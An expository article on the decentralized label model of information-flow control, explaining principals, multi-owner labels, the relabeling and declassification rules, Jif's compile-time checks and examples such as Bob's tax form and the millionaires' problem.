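# Decentralized labels: information-flow policies owned by mutually distrusting agents

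## Why is one central classification not enough when parties distrust each other?

The decentralized label model controls where information goes inside a computer system whose users do not trust one another. Myers and Liskov proposed it in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997). Every piece of data carries a label, which is a set of policies. Each policy belongs to one principal, a person, group, role or organization that can own policies, read data and give authority to programs. Only the principal that owns a policy may relax it.

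Earlier information-flow methods were developed for military computing, where a single authority decides how secret each document is and can later lower its classification. Myers and Liskov had in mind settings without such an authority, such as a bank with many customers or a person running software downloaded from a stranger.

### Opening a file, and what happens afterwards

Most protection on ordinary computers is access control. The system records which people and programs may read or change each file, and it checks every request against that record. As Li, Mao and Zdancewic note in *Information Integrity Policies*, access control does not limit what a program does with the data once it has read a file.

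*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov's longer article of 2000, gives the example of Bob, who keeps his tax figures in a spreadsheet he trusts. He wants a program called WebTax to turn them into a finished tax form, but he does not trust WebTax to respect his privacy. With access control, he can either deny WebTax the figures and get no form, or grant access and have no rule that prevents WebTax from sending his income to somebody else. Bob wants WebTax to read the figures and compute with them, while the system ensures that neither the figures nor anything derived from them reaches a third party.

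Information-flow control attaches a restriction to data, so that the restriction follows the data into every copy and every result computed from it.

The weakness of access control was known long before people downloaded software. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a program that displays parts of a document on a terminal and could have been written to also make a secret copy for its author. Offices that worked on paper faced much less risk from their tools, since only the person holding a pencil could use it to leak a classified document.

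Bob could try to inspect WebTax before he uses it. That is reasonable in a small system, but Myers and Liskov point out that the need for trust is transitive, so Bob must also trust any code that WebTax might pass his data to, and any code that might receive it from there. He could instead run WebTax in a sealed compartment, as Java did with downloaded programs in the 1990s. That approach largely prevents programs from sharing data, and it restricts harmless data as tightly as sensitive data.

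### Levels, and what may flow between them

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) introduced the standard way of stating flow rules. Every container of information, whether a file, a program variable or a user, belongs to a security class. A flow relation specifies which classes may pass information to which others, and a combining rule gives the class of any result computed from several inputs.

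The smallest useful classification has two classes, unconfidential and confidential. Unconfidential information may go anywhere, but confidential information may go only into confidential containers. A result that draws on both kinds is confidential, so an average of nine published salaries and one confidential salary is confidential.

Classes need not be ranked in a single order. Denning also considers a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, with a tag for each kind. A class is any combination of these tags, and medical information may flow only into containers that carry the medical tag. Neither the medical nor the financial class ranks above the other, and a file that mixes the two kinds of record must carry both tags.

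Write A → B when information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of a result computed from both. Denning argues that any consistent set of rules has the following properties:

- A → A, since copying a value onto itself is harmless.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could do in two permitted steps what the rules forbid in one.
- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, so that inputs may flow into the class of their own result.
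- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C. A container that may receive each input may also receive the combination.

The last two properties make A ⊕ B, the join of A and B, the least restrictive class that still respects the restrictions on both inputs. If there are also finitely many classes and one of them is below all the others, the classes form a lattice, which is an ordering in which any two elements have a lowest element above both and a highest element below both. The practical benefit is that a whole program obeys the flow relation if every step does.

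Finding every step is hard because information can move without anybody copying it. Suppose that b starts at 1 and a program contains the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran, because b is then still 1. Denning calls this an implicit flow. A monitor that watched only for copying would miss it, so the checker has to consider the condition as well as the assignment.

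Denning's rules govern individual operations. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer defined a property that the whole system should have, which they named noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that removing all of the first group's commands from any history of commands, then running the rest, would leave the second group's output unchanged.

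For a single program, Li and colleagues give a compact version. Let f take a secret input a and a public input b, and return a secret output c and a public output d. Then f is noninterfering if, for all a and a′,

f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d).

Only the secret output may change with the secret input a, so someone who sees just the public output d learns nothing about a.

The confidentiality rules discussed so far constrain who may read data and where it will go. Integrity rules instead constrain who may write data and where it came from. For instance, a program that generates encryption keys needs random numbers that no adversary has influenced. Kenneth Biba, whose work Landwehr surveys, saw in the 1970s that the same approach could serve both purposes. The definition above also works for integrity if "secret" is replaced with "tainted" and "public" with "untainted", so that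 tainted input must make no difference to untainted output.

The symmetry has a limit, though. Li and colleagues warn that integrity in this sense is weaker than what is needed in practice. A number from a trusted source can still be wrong, because trusted code can contain mistakes.

### Exceptions, and who gets to make them

Almost no useful program fully satisfies noninterference. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals that the right one is something else. WebTax has the same problem on a larger scale. It computes Bob's tax form using a proprietary database that might contain secret methods for minimizing tax. The database belongs to Preparer, Myers and Liskov's name for the firm that distributes the program. Because the finished form depends on the database, strict noninterference would forbid Preparer to give Bob the form. The leak is tolerable, though, because while Bob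 might be able to reconstruct some of the database by requesting and studying many forms, Preparer can charge more for each form than the information it reveals is worth.

Restrictions also accumulate because every join is at least as restrictive as its inputs. Long computations therefore tend towards results that nobody may read. Landwehr's survey describes an early example. When Thomas Hinke and Marvin Schaefer designed a secure database, they considered a rule that people could open a new file only if they had access to every file read by the process that wrote it. They recommended against it because users would probably end up writing data that only they could read.

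Practical systems need a way to relax restrictions deliberately. Declassification does this for confidentiality, and endorsement does it for integrity. In endorsement, a principal vouches for data that others have influenced, perhaps after checking a digital signature.

The older systems' rules did not provide for declassifying information. The best-known military model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s, forbids a program from reading information above its clearance or writing information to a lower level. Landwehr observes that the second rule is stricter than military practice, where people routinely remove the sensitive parts of documents and lower their classification. Bell and LaPadula allowed for this with the trusted subject, a program exempt from the ban on writing down because people rely on it not to abuse the exemption. Landwehr found little guidance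 in the model about which programs deserve this trust. Designers could obey the model and accept severe limits on what their systems could do, or get the functions they needed by relying heavily on trusted programs.

Goguen and Meseguer thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to admit components that may do anything. They proposed writing a precise policy for each such component and proving that the component follows it. This is an improvement because it narrows what the component can do, but somebody still has to write the policy. Their procedure starts by determining the security needs of "a given community", so it works best where the community can agree on those needs.

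### When no authority is common to all

A central classification can work in an army. The law backs the clearances, officials investigate the people who hold them, and a security officer helps a document's author decide its grade. People may complain about a particular decision, but they accept that someone is entitled to make it.

Bob and Preparer have nobody like that. Suppose they try the two-level scheme and mark both the tax figures and the database confidential. Clearance for confidential data would let Bob read his own form, but also Preparer's database. The same clearance would let Preparer read Bob's figures. The single mark records that the data is secret but not from whom, and Bob and Preparer want their data kept from different people.

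Separate tags, like those Denning uses for medical and financial records, work better at first. Bob's figures carry one tag, Preparer's database carries another, and neither party has clearance for the other's. But the finished form draws on both sources, so it carries both tags and neither party can read it until someone removes a tag. In the older systems a trusted subject does this, and it has power over both tags. Bob and Preparer would each have to believe that it will never release their data to suit the other. Each would have good reason to refuse if the other ran the program.

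A central classification relies on people outside the lattice: an authority who assigns each piece of data its class and an official who may later relax it. Myers and Liskov argue that in a decentralized system neither a universally trusted principal nor a single accepted classification makes sense. Their objection does not rule out lattices, which handle classes that cannot be ranked against each other well enough, and their own labels form one too.

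The military already had a way to leave control over a paper document's release with its source. Landwehr mentions the marking "Originator Controlled", which means that the originator must approve any further circulation.

In Myers and Liskov's model, every policy has an owner, and one piece of data can carry policies from several owners. Each owner may weaken only its own policy.

The tax form carries one policy owned by Bob and another owned by Preparer. Preparer checks what the form reveals about the database, finds it acceptable, and relaxes its own policy so that Bob can read the form. Bob's policy remains in force, so Preparer's decision does not expose Bob's income.

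### The same question about many agents

Some writers on AI safety have reached a related problem starting from biology. They use "membrane" to mean the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, through which all influence between the two should pass. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) gives the examples of a bacterium's cell membrane, a nation's borders, and a person's selection of the ideas that enter and leave the mind. These writers consider many agents together because agents need to deal with each other, and each has to keep control of its own boundary while opening it to exchanges it accepts.

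In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA. If each decides to open its own boundary, material crosses both boundaries without violating either. He also conjectures, explicitly as speculation, that groups of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries.

When a membrane fails, information can cross it outside the agent's sanctioned channels. This is called infiltration when the information moves inward and exfiltration when it moves outward. They correspond roughly to failures of integrity and confidentiality, respectively. Lakin tentatively associates exfiltration with privacy. He also says that a system has a "computational membrane" if each process has only the read and write privileges it needs and the system verifies what it receives and signs what it sends.

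## How does a label with several owners work?

The decentralized label model consists of principals, labels and a few rules for what programs may do with labeled data. Myers and Liskov revised the rules after their first paper, and their 2000 article contains the fuller version.

### Principals and the acts-for relation

A running program has the authority of a set of principals, which may be empty, and the system treats all the program's actions as approved by those principals.

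Principal p acts for principal q, written p ≽ q, if p has all the powers of q. Every principal acts for itself. The relation is also transitive, so if p acts for q and q acts for r, then p acts for r.

Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a small workplace. Amy and Bob both act for a principal called group, so either can read what the group may read and control the data that the group controls. A role called manager acts for both Amy and Bob. Carl currently fills that role, so he acts for manager and therefore for Amy, Bob and the group. Keeping his manager role separate from his role as a doctor helps him avoid leaking data between the two jobs.

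Members act for the group, but not the reverse. If the group also acted for its members, Amy could act for Bob through the group and would have all of his powers.

These relations don't need a central administrator. A program can add p ≽ q if it has sufficient authority from q. It doesn't need permission from p, because p only gains power. In the basic model, q delegates either all of its power or none, though Myers and Liskov explain that an extended version could separate the power to read on q's behalf from the power to relax q's policies.

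### Policies and labels

A policy has the form "owner: readers". Bob's tax figures carry the label {Bob: Bob}, which means Bob owns the policy and allows only himself to read the data. He has to list himself because owners are not automatically readers. The policy "Bob: ", with nothing after the colon, allows no readers.

Semicolons separate the policies in a label. Consider

{o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}.

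The owner o1 accepts r1 and r2 as readers, and the owner o2 accepts r2 and r3. Users can read the data only if they satisfy every policy, by acting for at least one reader on each owner's list. Only r2 is on both lists, so in this example only r2 and anyone who acts for r2 can read the data. A principal that acted for both r1 and r3 would also satisfy both policies. The example contains no such principal, but the possibility affects the rules for relabeling.

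The label records each owner's readers separately because an owner may later change its list. If o1 decides to accept r3, for example, then r3 can read the data, because o2 had already accepted r3. A shorter label that recorded only o1 and o2 as the owners and r2 as the reader would protect the data equally well until that change, but the system could not then tell whether o2 objected to r3.

All the policies in a label must hold at once, so a label works like a list of conditions joined by "and". Some later systems have more flexible labels. For example, the disjunction category labels in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) are Boolean formulas over principals.

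### Four safe ways to change a label

Variables in a program also have labels, which stay fixed. When a program reads a value from a variable, the value takes on that variable's label, whatever label it had before. Storing a value in a variable with a different label therefore relabels the value. Without special authority, this is safe only if the new label is at least as restrictive as the old one.

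In their 1997 paper, Myers and Liskov decided against storing a changeable label next to each value because the stored label would itself become a channel for information, and because a compiler could no longer check the program in advance.

A program can therefore safely process data that none of its principals may read. WebTax can do arithmetic on Bob's income because it can only write the results to places whose labels are at least as restrictive. Information leaks only when it leaves the system, so output channels such as printers and network connections also have labels, and the same rule applies to writing to them.

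Myers and Liskov identify four changes that are always safe:

- **Remove a reader.** This can't give anyone new access. It might not take any away either, if the removed reader acts for another reader still on the list.
- **Add a policy.** All the old policies remain in force, so the new one can only restrict the data further.
- **Add a reader who acts for an existing reader.** The new reader already had access, because acting for a reader includes the power to read what that reader may read.
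- **Replace an owner with a principal that acts for it.** Only programs with an owner's authority can weaken its policy. If Carl replaces manager as the owner, programs with Carl's authority can still weaken the policy, but programs with only manager's authority no longer can.

Programs can combine these steps. For example, a program can change {amy: manager} to {amy: carl} by adding Carl, who acts for manager, and then removing manager.

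### The complete relabeling rule

A compiler needs a direct way to tell whether some sequence of safe steps leads from one label to another. Write o(I) for the owner of a policy I, and r(I) for the readers it lists. The full set of readers it allows, including implied ones, is

R(I) = {p : p ≽ p′ for some p′ in r(I)}.

A policy J covers a policy I, written I ⊑ J, when

o(J) ≽ o(I) and R(J) ⊆ R(I).

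For whole labels, L1 ⊑ L2 when every policy in L1 has some policy in L2 that covers it. A program may then relabel data from L1 to L2 without special authority.

The condition on readers ensures that policy J admits nobody whom policy I excludes. The condition on owners limits who can weaken the policy later. A policy's owner is the least powerful principal that can weaken it, so a safe relabeling must keep the same owner or replace it with one at least as powerful.

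Relabeling data from L1 = {bob: amy, bob} to L2 = {bob: bob; amy: carl} is safe. L1 has one policy, and "bob: bob" covers it because it has the same owner and fewer readers. The policy "amy: carl" covers nothing in L1, but it only adds a restriction. In the workplace described above, only Carl can now read the data. Amy's policy lists him by name, and Bob's policy admits him because he acts for Bob. Bob has lost access because he does not act for Carl.

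By contrast, the relabeling from {Bob: Bob} to { } fails. The empty label is used for data that may go anywhere and for output channels such as an untrusted network connection. It contains no policy to cover Bob's, so WebTax cannot send his tax figures over that connection.

A relabeling can also fail when the readers stay the same. Data labeled {bob: bob} cannot be relabeled {amy: bob} because Amy does not act for Bob. Under the new label, a program with Amy's authority could add readers that Bob never accepted.

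### When the acts-for relation changes

People change jobs and groups gain members, so the acts-for relation may change between compiling a program and running it. Jif (Java Information Flow), the extension of Java that Myers and Liskov describe, therefore has an actsFor statement, which tests at run time whether one principal acts for another and skips the code inside if not. The compiler may assume the relation only while checking that code. Any relation the compiler used must therefore hold when the code runs, but other relations, and even principals, may exist that the compiler had no information about.

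*Complete, Safe Information Flow with Decentralized Labels* (Myers and Liskov, 1998) gives labels a formal meaning and presents a relabeling rule that is both sound and complete. The rule is sound because any relabeling that passes the check at compile time is still safe at run time, no matter how many acts-for relations have been added since. J covers I only if every reader listed in J acts for some reader listed in I. Anyone who later comes to act for a reader in J will also, by transitivity, act for a reader in I, so new relations cannot break this condition.

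The rule is complete because it permits every relabeling that is safe in this sense, so any more permissive rule would also allow some that could be unsafe.

The rule rejects some relabelings that look harmless, such as a change from {o: r2} to {o: r1, r2; o: r2, r3}, where r1, r2 and r3 are unrelated. Only r2 can currently read the data under either label, but neither of the new policies covers the old one by itself, because one also allows r1 and the other also allows r3.

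If a new employee takes over the duties of both r1 and r3, she acts for both, so she satisfies both policies in the new label and can read the data. She could not read it under the old label because she does not act for r2. Myers and Liskov use this kind of case to explain why each old policy must be covered by a single policy in the new label, rather than by several in combination.

The soundness argument allows for new acts-for relations but not for the withdrawal of relations that a program relies on. Myers and Liskov assume such withdrawals will be infrequent. Soundness also does not protect owners from delegation by their own readers. For example, r1 and r3 did not need o's permission to give the new employee their powers.

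### Combining data from several owners

A result computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels, as in Denning's model. Because a label is a set of policies, the join is simply the union:

L1 ⊔ L2 = L1 ∪ L2.

When WebTax combines Bob's figures with Preparer's database, the intermediate results are labeled {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}. They have no effective readers until an owner declassifies them.

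A union can contain redundant policies. Joining {amy: bob} with {amy: bob, carl} gives a label with two policies, but the stricter one covers the other, so the system can shorten the label to {amy: bob}.

Myers and Liskov's 1997 paper defined the join differently. Each owner had a single set of readers, and when the same owner appeared in both labels, the join took the intersection of the two sets. Joining {amy: bob, carl} with {amy: carl, dave} would have given {amy: carl}. The later rule keeps both of Amy's policies, which matters if someone acts for both Bob and Dave but not for Carl. Both inputs permit that person to read, but the old join did not, so it was more restrictive than it needed to be.

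ORAC, an earlier model that approximated the military's "Originator Controlled" marking, also merged policies that had the same owner. According to Myers and Liskov, ORAC therefore lacked some important lattice properties.

Decentralized labels form a lattice if equally restrictive labels count as the same label. The bottom is { }, the label for data that can go anywhere, and the top is a label that every principal owns and that allows no readers. If L1 ⊑ L2, then L1 ⊔ L3 ⊑ L2 ⊔ L3 for any label L3, so a program can tighten Bob's part of a joint label without considering Preparer's part.

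The mathematics becomes harder if two organizations each run their own system. Myers and Liskov warn that data could travel from one computer to another and return with a weaker label than it had at the start, unless someone chooses the labels of the connecting channels carefully. Bhardwaj and Prasad (2020), in *Secure Information Flow Connections*, studied this problem. Let α translate the first organization's labels into the second's, and let γ translate them back. One of their requirements is that

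l ⊑ γ(α(l)) for every label l of the first organization,

with a matching condition for the second. A round trip can then make a label stricter but never weaker. They use a pair of translations called a Lagois connection, which satisfies these conditions and also avoids making labels needlessly strict. For decentralized labels, they prove that a Lagois connection between the two organizations' principal hierarchies produces one between their labels. The organizations therefore only need to settle how their principals correspond, and don't have to negotiate a translation for every label.

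### Checking a program before it runs

The rules so far cover values that a program copies or computes with, but not Denning's implicit flows. Suppose that b is secret, x is public, and a program contains these lines:

x = 0;
if (b) x = 1;

A run-time monitor could stop the program at the second assignment, but the program reaches that assignment only when b is true, so anyone who saw the program continue would learn that b is false.

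The monitor could also inspect the code the program skipped, but in general this would mean evaluating every possible path through the program. It could instead restrict everything the program writes after reading b, but Myers and Liskov consider this too restrictive to be practical.

In Jif, the compiler does most of the checking instead. If a compile-time check fails, this reveals something about the program but nothing about the data it will process. To catch implicit flows, the compiler gives every statement a program-counter label, or pc label, which represents what someone could learn from the fact that the statement ran. If b has the label {Bob: Bob} and x has the label { }, the check works as follows:

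1. At the start, the pc label is { }, because the fact that the program has started reveals nothing secret.
2. Inside the "if" statement, the pc label becomes {Bob: Bob}, because this code runs only when b is true.
3. Every expression gets a label at least as restrictive as the pc label. The number 1 is not secret in itself, but here it has the label {Bob: Bob}.
4. Storing it in x would require {Bob: Bob} ⊑ { }. This is false, so the compiler rejects the program.

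The compiler rejects it whatever the value of b. Code after the "if" statement runs in either case, so the secret does not have to restrict the rest of the program.

Jif extends Java's types with labels. For example, a programmer can declare a variable as int{Bob: Bob}, which makes it an integer that Bob owns and that only he, or someone who acts for him, can read. The compiler infers many of the other labels. Because label checking resembles type checking, programmers can check two modules separately and then combine them into one secure module, provided that each uses the other according to its declared types and labels.

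Myers and Liskov demonstrate the language with a routine that checks passwords. The stored passwords carry a policy that allows no readers and is owned by a principal called root. The routine records a match inside an "if" statement that depends on those passwords, so the variable holding the answer acquires root's policy through the pc label. The routine needs root's authority to declassify the answer before returning it. The code differs from ordinary Java mainly in three annotations: the label on the passwords, the grant of root's authority, and the declassification.

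Some checks have to wait until the program runs, and Myers and Liskov give file systems as an example. Jif lets programs handle labels as values and test them, and the compiler checks that the result of such a test does not itself leak information. Myers's doctoral thesis, *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (1999), describes a working compiler for the language, then called JFlow. Most checks happen at compile time, so the compiled programs need few extra tests as they run.

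The soundness proof covers only the relabeling rule, which is one part of Jif. In 2000, Myers and Liskov had not proved that the whole language enforces noninterference. Features such as objects and inheritance made the standard proof techniques hard to apply.

### Policies about who has influenced the data

Integrity policies have the form "owner: writers". The policy "o: w1, w2" is o's guarantee that only w1 and w2 have affected the data. A variable with this policy can accept a value labeled {o: w1}, but not one labeled {o: w1, w3}, unless w3 acts for one of the permitted writers. The relabeling rule is the reverse of the confidentiality rule. Adding a writer or removing a policy is safe because either change weakens the guarantee and so limits what programs may use the data for. The label { } offers no guarantee, so it is the most restrictive integrity label, although it is the least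 restrictive confidentiality label. Code also needs integrity labels, since a routine that is supposed to add two numbers could return something else without touching any other data. Myers and Liskov show that a system can enforce both kinds of policy together. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes later models in which a label is an ordered pair, with one part for confidentiality and one for integrity.

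### Owned policies for other purposes

Policies with owners can also be used outside information flow. A software company, for instance, may want to restrict how customers use a program that is already on their computers. *Owned Policies for Information Security* (Chen and Chong, 2004) presents a general framework for policies that let the owner of an item of information restrict its use, and applies the idea to access control, software licensing and information flow.

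Chen and Chong's framework also addresses the problem that the acts-for relation poses for Jif. Whether one policy is stricter than another may depend on facts about the system that change before or during a run, so someone who analyzes a program in advance may only partly know how its policies relate. They show that the framework still supports reasoning about owned policies with this partial knowledge. They also give tractability results for inferring policies, which generalizes what Jif's compiler does when it fills in labels that a programmer has left out.

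## What may an owner release without asking the others?

Before Bob can read his tax form, Preparer has to relax its policy on the form. Preparer can do this without consulting anyone, but only through a program that runs with its authority.

### How a program gets and uses authority

In Jif, every class (a unit of Java code) declares the most authority it will need, and the routines inside it claim some or all of that authority. Nobody can install a class that declares root's authority without root's permission. Otherwise anyone could gain root's powers by naming root at the top of a program. A routine can also grant some of its authority to a routine it calls.

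A program that has an owner's authority still weakens a label only where the programmer has written an explicit declassify operation. As Myers and Liskov explained in 1997, a program might otherwise leak information that it had the right to release but that its author never meant to. The operation copies the data with a weaker label and leaves the original unchanged. In the copy's label, the owner's policy may list extra readers or be removed. Removing it has the same effect as listing every principal as a reader.

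To state the rule, take each principal p in the program's authority and form the policy "p: ", which p owns and which allows no readers. Let LA be the label that consists of all these policies. The program may declassify data from L1 to L2 if

L1 ⊑ L2 ⊔ LA.

LA represents the restrictions the program can drop. Each policy in L1 must be covered by a policy in L2 or LA. Because "p: " allows no readers, it covers every policy owned by p or by a principal p acts for. It cannot cover any other policy, because the owner of a covering policy must be the original owner or act for the original owner. Any policy in L1 that LA does not cover must therefore be covered by L2, as it would be if the program had no authority.

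If the authority is empty, LA is empty too, and only the ordinary relabeling rule applies. In the workplace example, Carl acts for Amy, so a program with his authority can relax her policies as well as his own. Either of them can release Amy's data without asking the other.

### Bob's tax form, step by step

Bob gives the spreadsheet his authority. WebTax has Preparer's authority and none of Bob's, so for WebTax LA = {Preparer: }. The form then takes four steps to reach Bob:

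1. WebTax stores Bob's figures in a variable with the label {Bob: Bob}. The figures already had this label, so the step needs no authority.
2. WebTax combines the figures with the database, whose label is {Preparer: Preparer}. The result gets the join, {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}. Bob's policy excludes Preparer and Preparer's policy excludes Bob, so nobody can read it.
3. WebTax completes the form and declassifies it to {Bob: Bob}. The rule requires {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} ⊑ {Bob: Bob; Preparer: }. This holds because "Bob: Bob" covers itself and "Preparer: " covers "Preparer: Preparer".
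4. The form goes to an output channel with the label {Bob: Bob}, such as Bob's screen. Only a principal that can act for Bob can set up this channel, because the channel has to remove Bob's policy as the data leaves the system.

Suppose instead that WebTax tries to send the form to an untrusted network location, whose label is { }. The rule would require

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} ⊑ { } ⊔ {Preparer: } = {Preparer: }.

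Preparer's policy is covered, but the attempt fails because Preparer does not act for Bob, so Bob's policy is not covered. It would also fail for a single digit computed from Bob's figures. WebTax also cannot add Preparer to Bob's list of readers, because "Bob: Bob, Preparer" does not cover "Bob: Bob".

WebTax could, however, send Preparer's database to the network, because {Preparer: Preparer} ⊑ {Preparer: } holds. Preparer's authority puts only Preparer's own data at risk, so Preparer has reason to limit which code runs with it. Myers and Liskov suggest giving the authority only to a small top-level routine that releases the finished form, so that a bug elsewhere in WebTax cannot release the database.

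In step 3, Preparer gives up more than Bob needs in order to read the form. Once Preparer's policy is gone, the spreadsheet can use Bob's authority to publish the form. Preparer could instead have kept its policy and added Bob as a reader, which would give the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer, Bob}. Bob could still read the form, but a program with only his authority could not send it to the network. (He could copy it from the screen by hand, since the model treats users as outside the system.)

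### Why each owner keeps its own list of readers

Suppose the tax form had the shorter kind of label, with one list of owners and one shared list of readers. The owners would be Bob and Preparer, and the list of readers would be empty.

Now Preparer wants to let Bob read the form. If Preparer removes itself from the list of owners, the list of readers is still empty. Bob had allowed himself as a reader from the start, but the label no longer records this, so he would have to use his own authority to add himself again. If the system instead let any owner add readers to the shared list, Preparer could add Bob, but it could also add itself and read Bob's income.

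Keeping separate lists avoids this choice. When Preparer removes its policy, Bob's original policy remains and determines who can read the form.

### One veto for each owner

Suppose that n principals each contribute data to a computation, that none of them acts for another, and that each allows only itself to read its data. The result has the label

{p1: p1; p2: p2; …; pn: pn}.

The first principal, p1, satisfies only its own policy, so it can read the result only after the other n − 1 owners have each added it as a reader or removed their policies. If p1 and p2 both want to read the result, all n owners must act, because p1 and p2 must also admit each other.

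With two owners, each needs the other's permission. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) gives a program for a well-known puzzle in which two millionaires, Alice and Bob, want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. The answer depends on both secrets, so neither may see it at first. The program contains two declassify operations, one to release the answer to Alice and one to release it to Bob.

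If ten owners all want to see a joint result, each has to add the other nine as readers, which takes 90 permissions. If all ten act for the same group principal, each owner still has to change its own reader list, but only to add the group, so ten changes are enough.

Because each owner has a veto, the others cannot release the result to anyone that owner excludes, even if they all collude. The owner doesn't need to know who the others are or what they have agreed. If Preparer sold WebTax to a thousand customers, Bob's policy would still hold against all of them.

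However, a single owner can block everyone else from releasing the data. An owner might refuse in order to bargain for payment, or it might have gone out of business without giving anyone its authority. Each new source can add another veto, even if it adds no information to the result. For example, if a program multiplies an owner's figure by zero, the product still carries that owner's policy.

Owners can reduce this cost by giving permission in advance. Myers and Liskov's 1997 paper describes a medical study that works this way. The patient's history starts with the label {Patient: Patient, Hospital}, and four releases lead to publication:

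1. A data extractor with the patient's authority produces an abridged record and labels it {Researchers: Patient, Researchers}.
2. The researchers want to use a statistics package from another supplier, so they change the label to {Researchers: Researchers, Supplier}.
3. The package combines the record with its own database, whose label is {Supplier: Supplier}. The result carries both policies, and only the supplier can read it. The package then uses the supplier's authority to remove the supplier's policy, so the researchers can read the result.
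4. The researchers remove their policy and publish.

Each release uses one owner's authority. The patient cannot veto publication because the extractor replaced the patient's policy in the first step. The original history keeps its label, but the patient has to trust the extractor to remove names and other identifying details from the copy.

In step 3, the supplier doesn't have to remove its policy until the package has finished the calculation. This is possible because declassification, like ordinary relabeling, can change one part of a joint label without affecting the rest. Otherwise, the package would have to declassify its database before combining it with the patient's record, leaving the database unprotected during the calculation.

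Owners can also give their authority to one program that they all trust. In the same paper, Myers and Liskov describe a bank that lets its customers own their account data. The bank may read a customer's deposit request, but it cannot remove the customer's policy, so it cannot add the amount to its private record of total assets. A small program called the totaller adds the amount with the authority of both the bank and the customer. They suggest that the totaller could be a certified industry-standard component or part of an audit facility outside the bank's control.

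Delegation can also make a veto meaningless. In the hospital example in Myers's thesis, a health maintenance organization (HMO) keeps patients' records and passes them to doctors. A program releases a patient's record to a doctor after the patient makes an authenticated request. But the program runs with the authority of the HMO's record-keeping principal, which acts for every patient, so under the declassification rule the program could release the record without a request. The patient owns the policy but depends on the HMO to write a program that waits for the request.

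### A different lattice for each owner

Myers and Liskov remark that declassification gives each principal a somewhat different lattice of labels, since a program can remove the policies of any principal whose authority it has. For a program with no authority, the joint label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} is strictly more restrictive than {Bob: Bob}, so data can move from {Bob: Bob} to the joint label but not back. A program with Preparer's authority can move data in both directions, which makes the two labels equivalent. For a program with Bob's authority, the joint label is instead equivalent to {Preparer: Preparer}.

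This idea has a general mathematical form in the label algebras of Montagu, Pierce and colleagues, in *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels*. A label algebra has a separate flow relation ⊑A for each authority A. For the decentralized label model,

L1 ⊑A L2 means L1 ⊑ L2 ⊔ LA.

For a program with no authority, this relation is the ordinary one. More authority can add permitted flows but never remove them. Declassification is a flow that the program's authority permits but the ordinary relation does not. The join of two labels doesn't depend on authority, so programs with different authority label a combined result the same way.

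Montagu and colleagues also prove a version of noninterference for a small programming language with such labels. Ordinary noninterference fails as soon as a program declassifies anything, so they treat everything that the program's authority could release as already visible to the observer. Changing the remaining inputs must then not affect what the observer sees when the program finishes. In the tax example, if WebTax has only Preparer's authority, Preparer's database counts as visible but Bob's figures are still protected, so changing Bob's income cannot change any result labeled { }.

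Two systems can have similar labels and still differ in who may relax them. Montagu and colleagues compared the confidentiality part of the decentralized label model, without acts-for relations, with the Boolean formulas of disjunction category labels. They could translate labels in both directions if they ignored authority, but neither system could reproduce the other once they included it.

### What the owner has to judge

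The declassification rule determines who may release data, but not how much the release reveals. The check is the same whether Preparer removes its policy from a tax form that contains one number or from one that contains the whole database. Myers and Liskov leave it to Preparer to judge how much to reveal.

They treat the password routine similarly. They estimate that each attempt reveals far less than one bit on average if root's passwords are hard to guess, and the programmer decides that this leak is acceptable. Someone who tries every possible password will eventually find the right one, but the labels don't record the number of attempts. A thousand answers from the routine carry the same label as one, so root's authority is enough to release them all.

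In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify methods of controlling release by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They place the decentralized label model under "who". A rule about only one of these can leave another open to abuse. For example, a shop might let its staff see any four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. This limits what each release contains, but an attacker who can choose the digits can learn the whole number after a few purchases.

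Sabelfeld and Sands's main concern about ownership-based systems is that an attacker could exploit an owner's release. Myers warns of this in his thesis when discussing WebTax. If outside callers can invoke the routine that removes Preparer's policy, Bob might be able to use it to declassify other data that Preparer owns. The declassification rule would permit this because the routine has Preparer's authority.

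Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Myers proposed later, is a partial remedy. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. Ren and colleagues use a practical version, in which a program may declassify data only if the data is at least as trusted as it is secret. In the millionaires' program, Alice and Bob each trust the other not to tamper with the computation, so the compiler allows the program to release the answer. Without that assumption, the compiler would reject the release because either of them could have corrupted the answer.

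The tax form would fail the same test if Preparer did not trust Bob's figures, because they influence what the form reveals about the database. Preparer would first have to endorse the figures, perhaps after checking that they are plausible and were not chosen to expose a particular entry.

Even robust declassification does not limit what a program releases if no attacker has influenced the release. If Preparer's own programmer mistakenly includes the whole database in every form, the program can still satisfy robust declassification.

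## What must the owners still trust in common?

Bob and Preparer do not have to trust each other, but so far they have relied on the same computer to enforce both of their policies. They have also relied on a single acts-for relation, and on their own programs to release data only when they should. Later work reduces all three kinds of reliance but eliminates none of them.

### The computer that enforces the labels

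Myers and Liskov concede that Preparer cannot expect any secrecy if WebTax runs on a computer that Bob completely controls. Labels restrict programs that have passed the checker, but Bob could bypass the checker on his own machine and take the database directly.

They therefore assume a trusted execution platform, made up of hardware that nobody has tampered with, a sound operating system, a reliable way to authenticate users, and the checker that approves each program. They would have preferred not to trust the Jif compiler and to check its output with a verifier instead. But every owner must trust even a small platform, and a network of computers run by different firms may not contain a platform they all trust.

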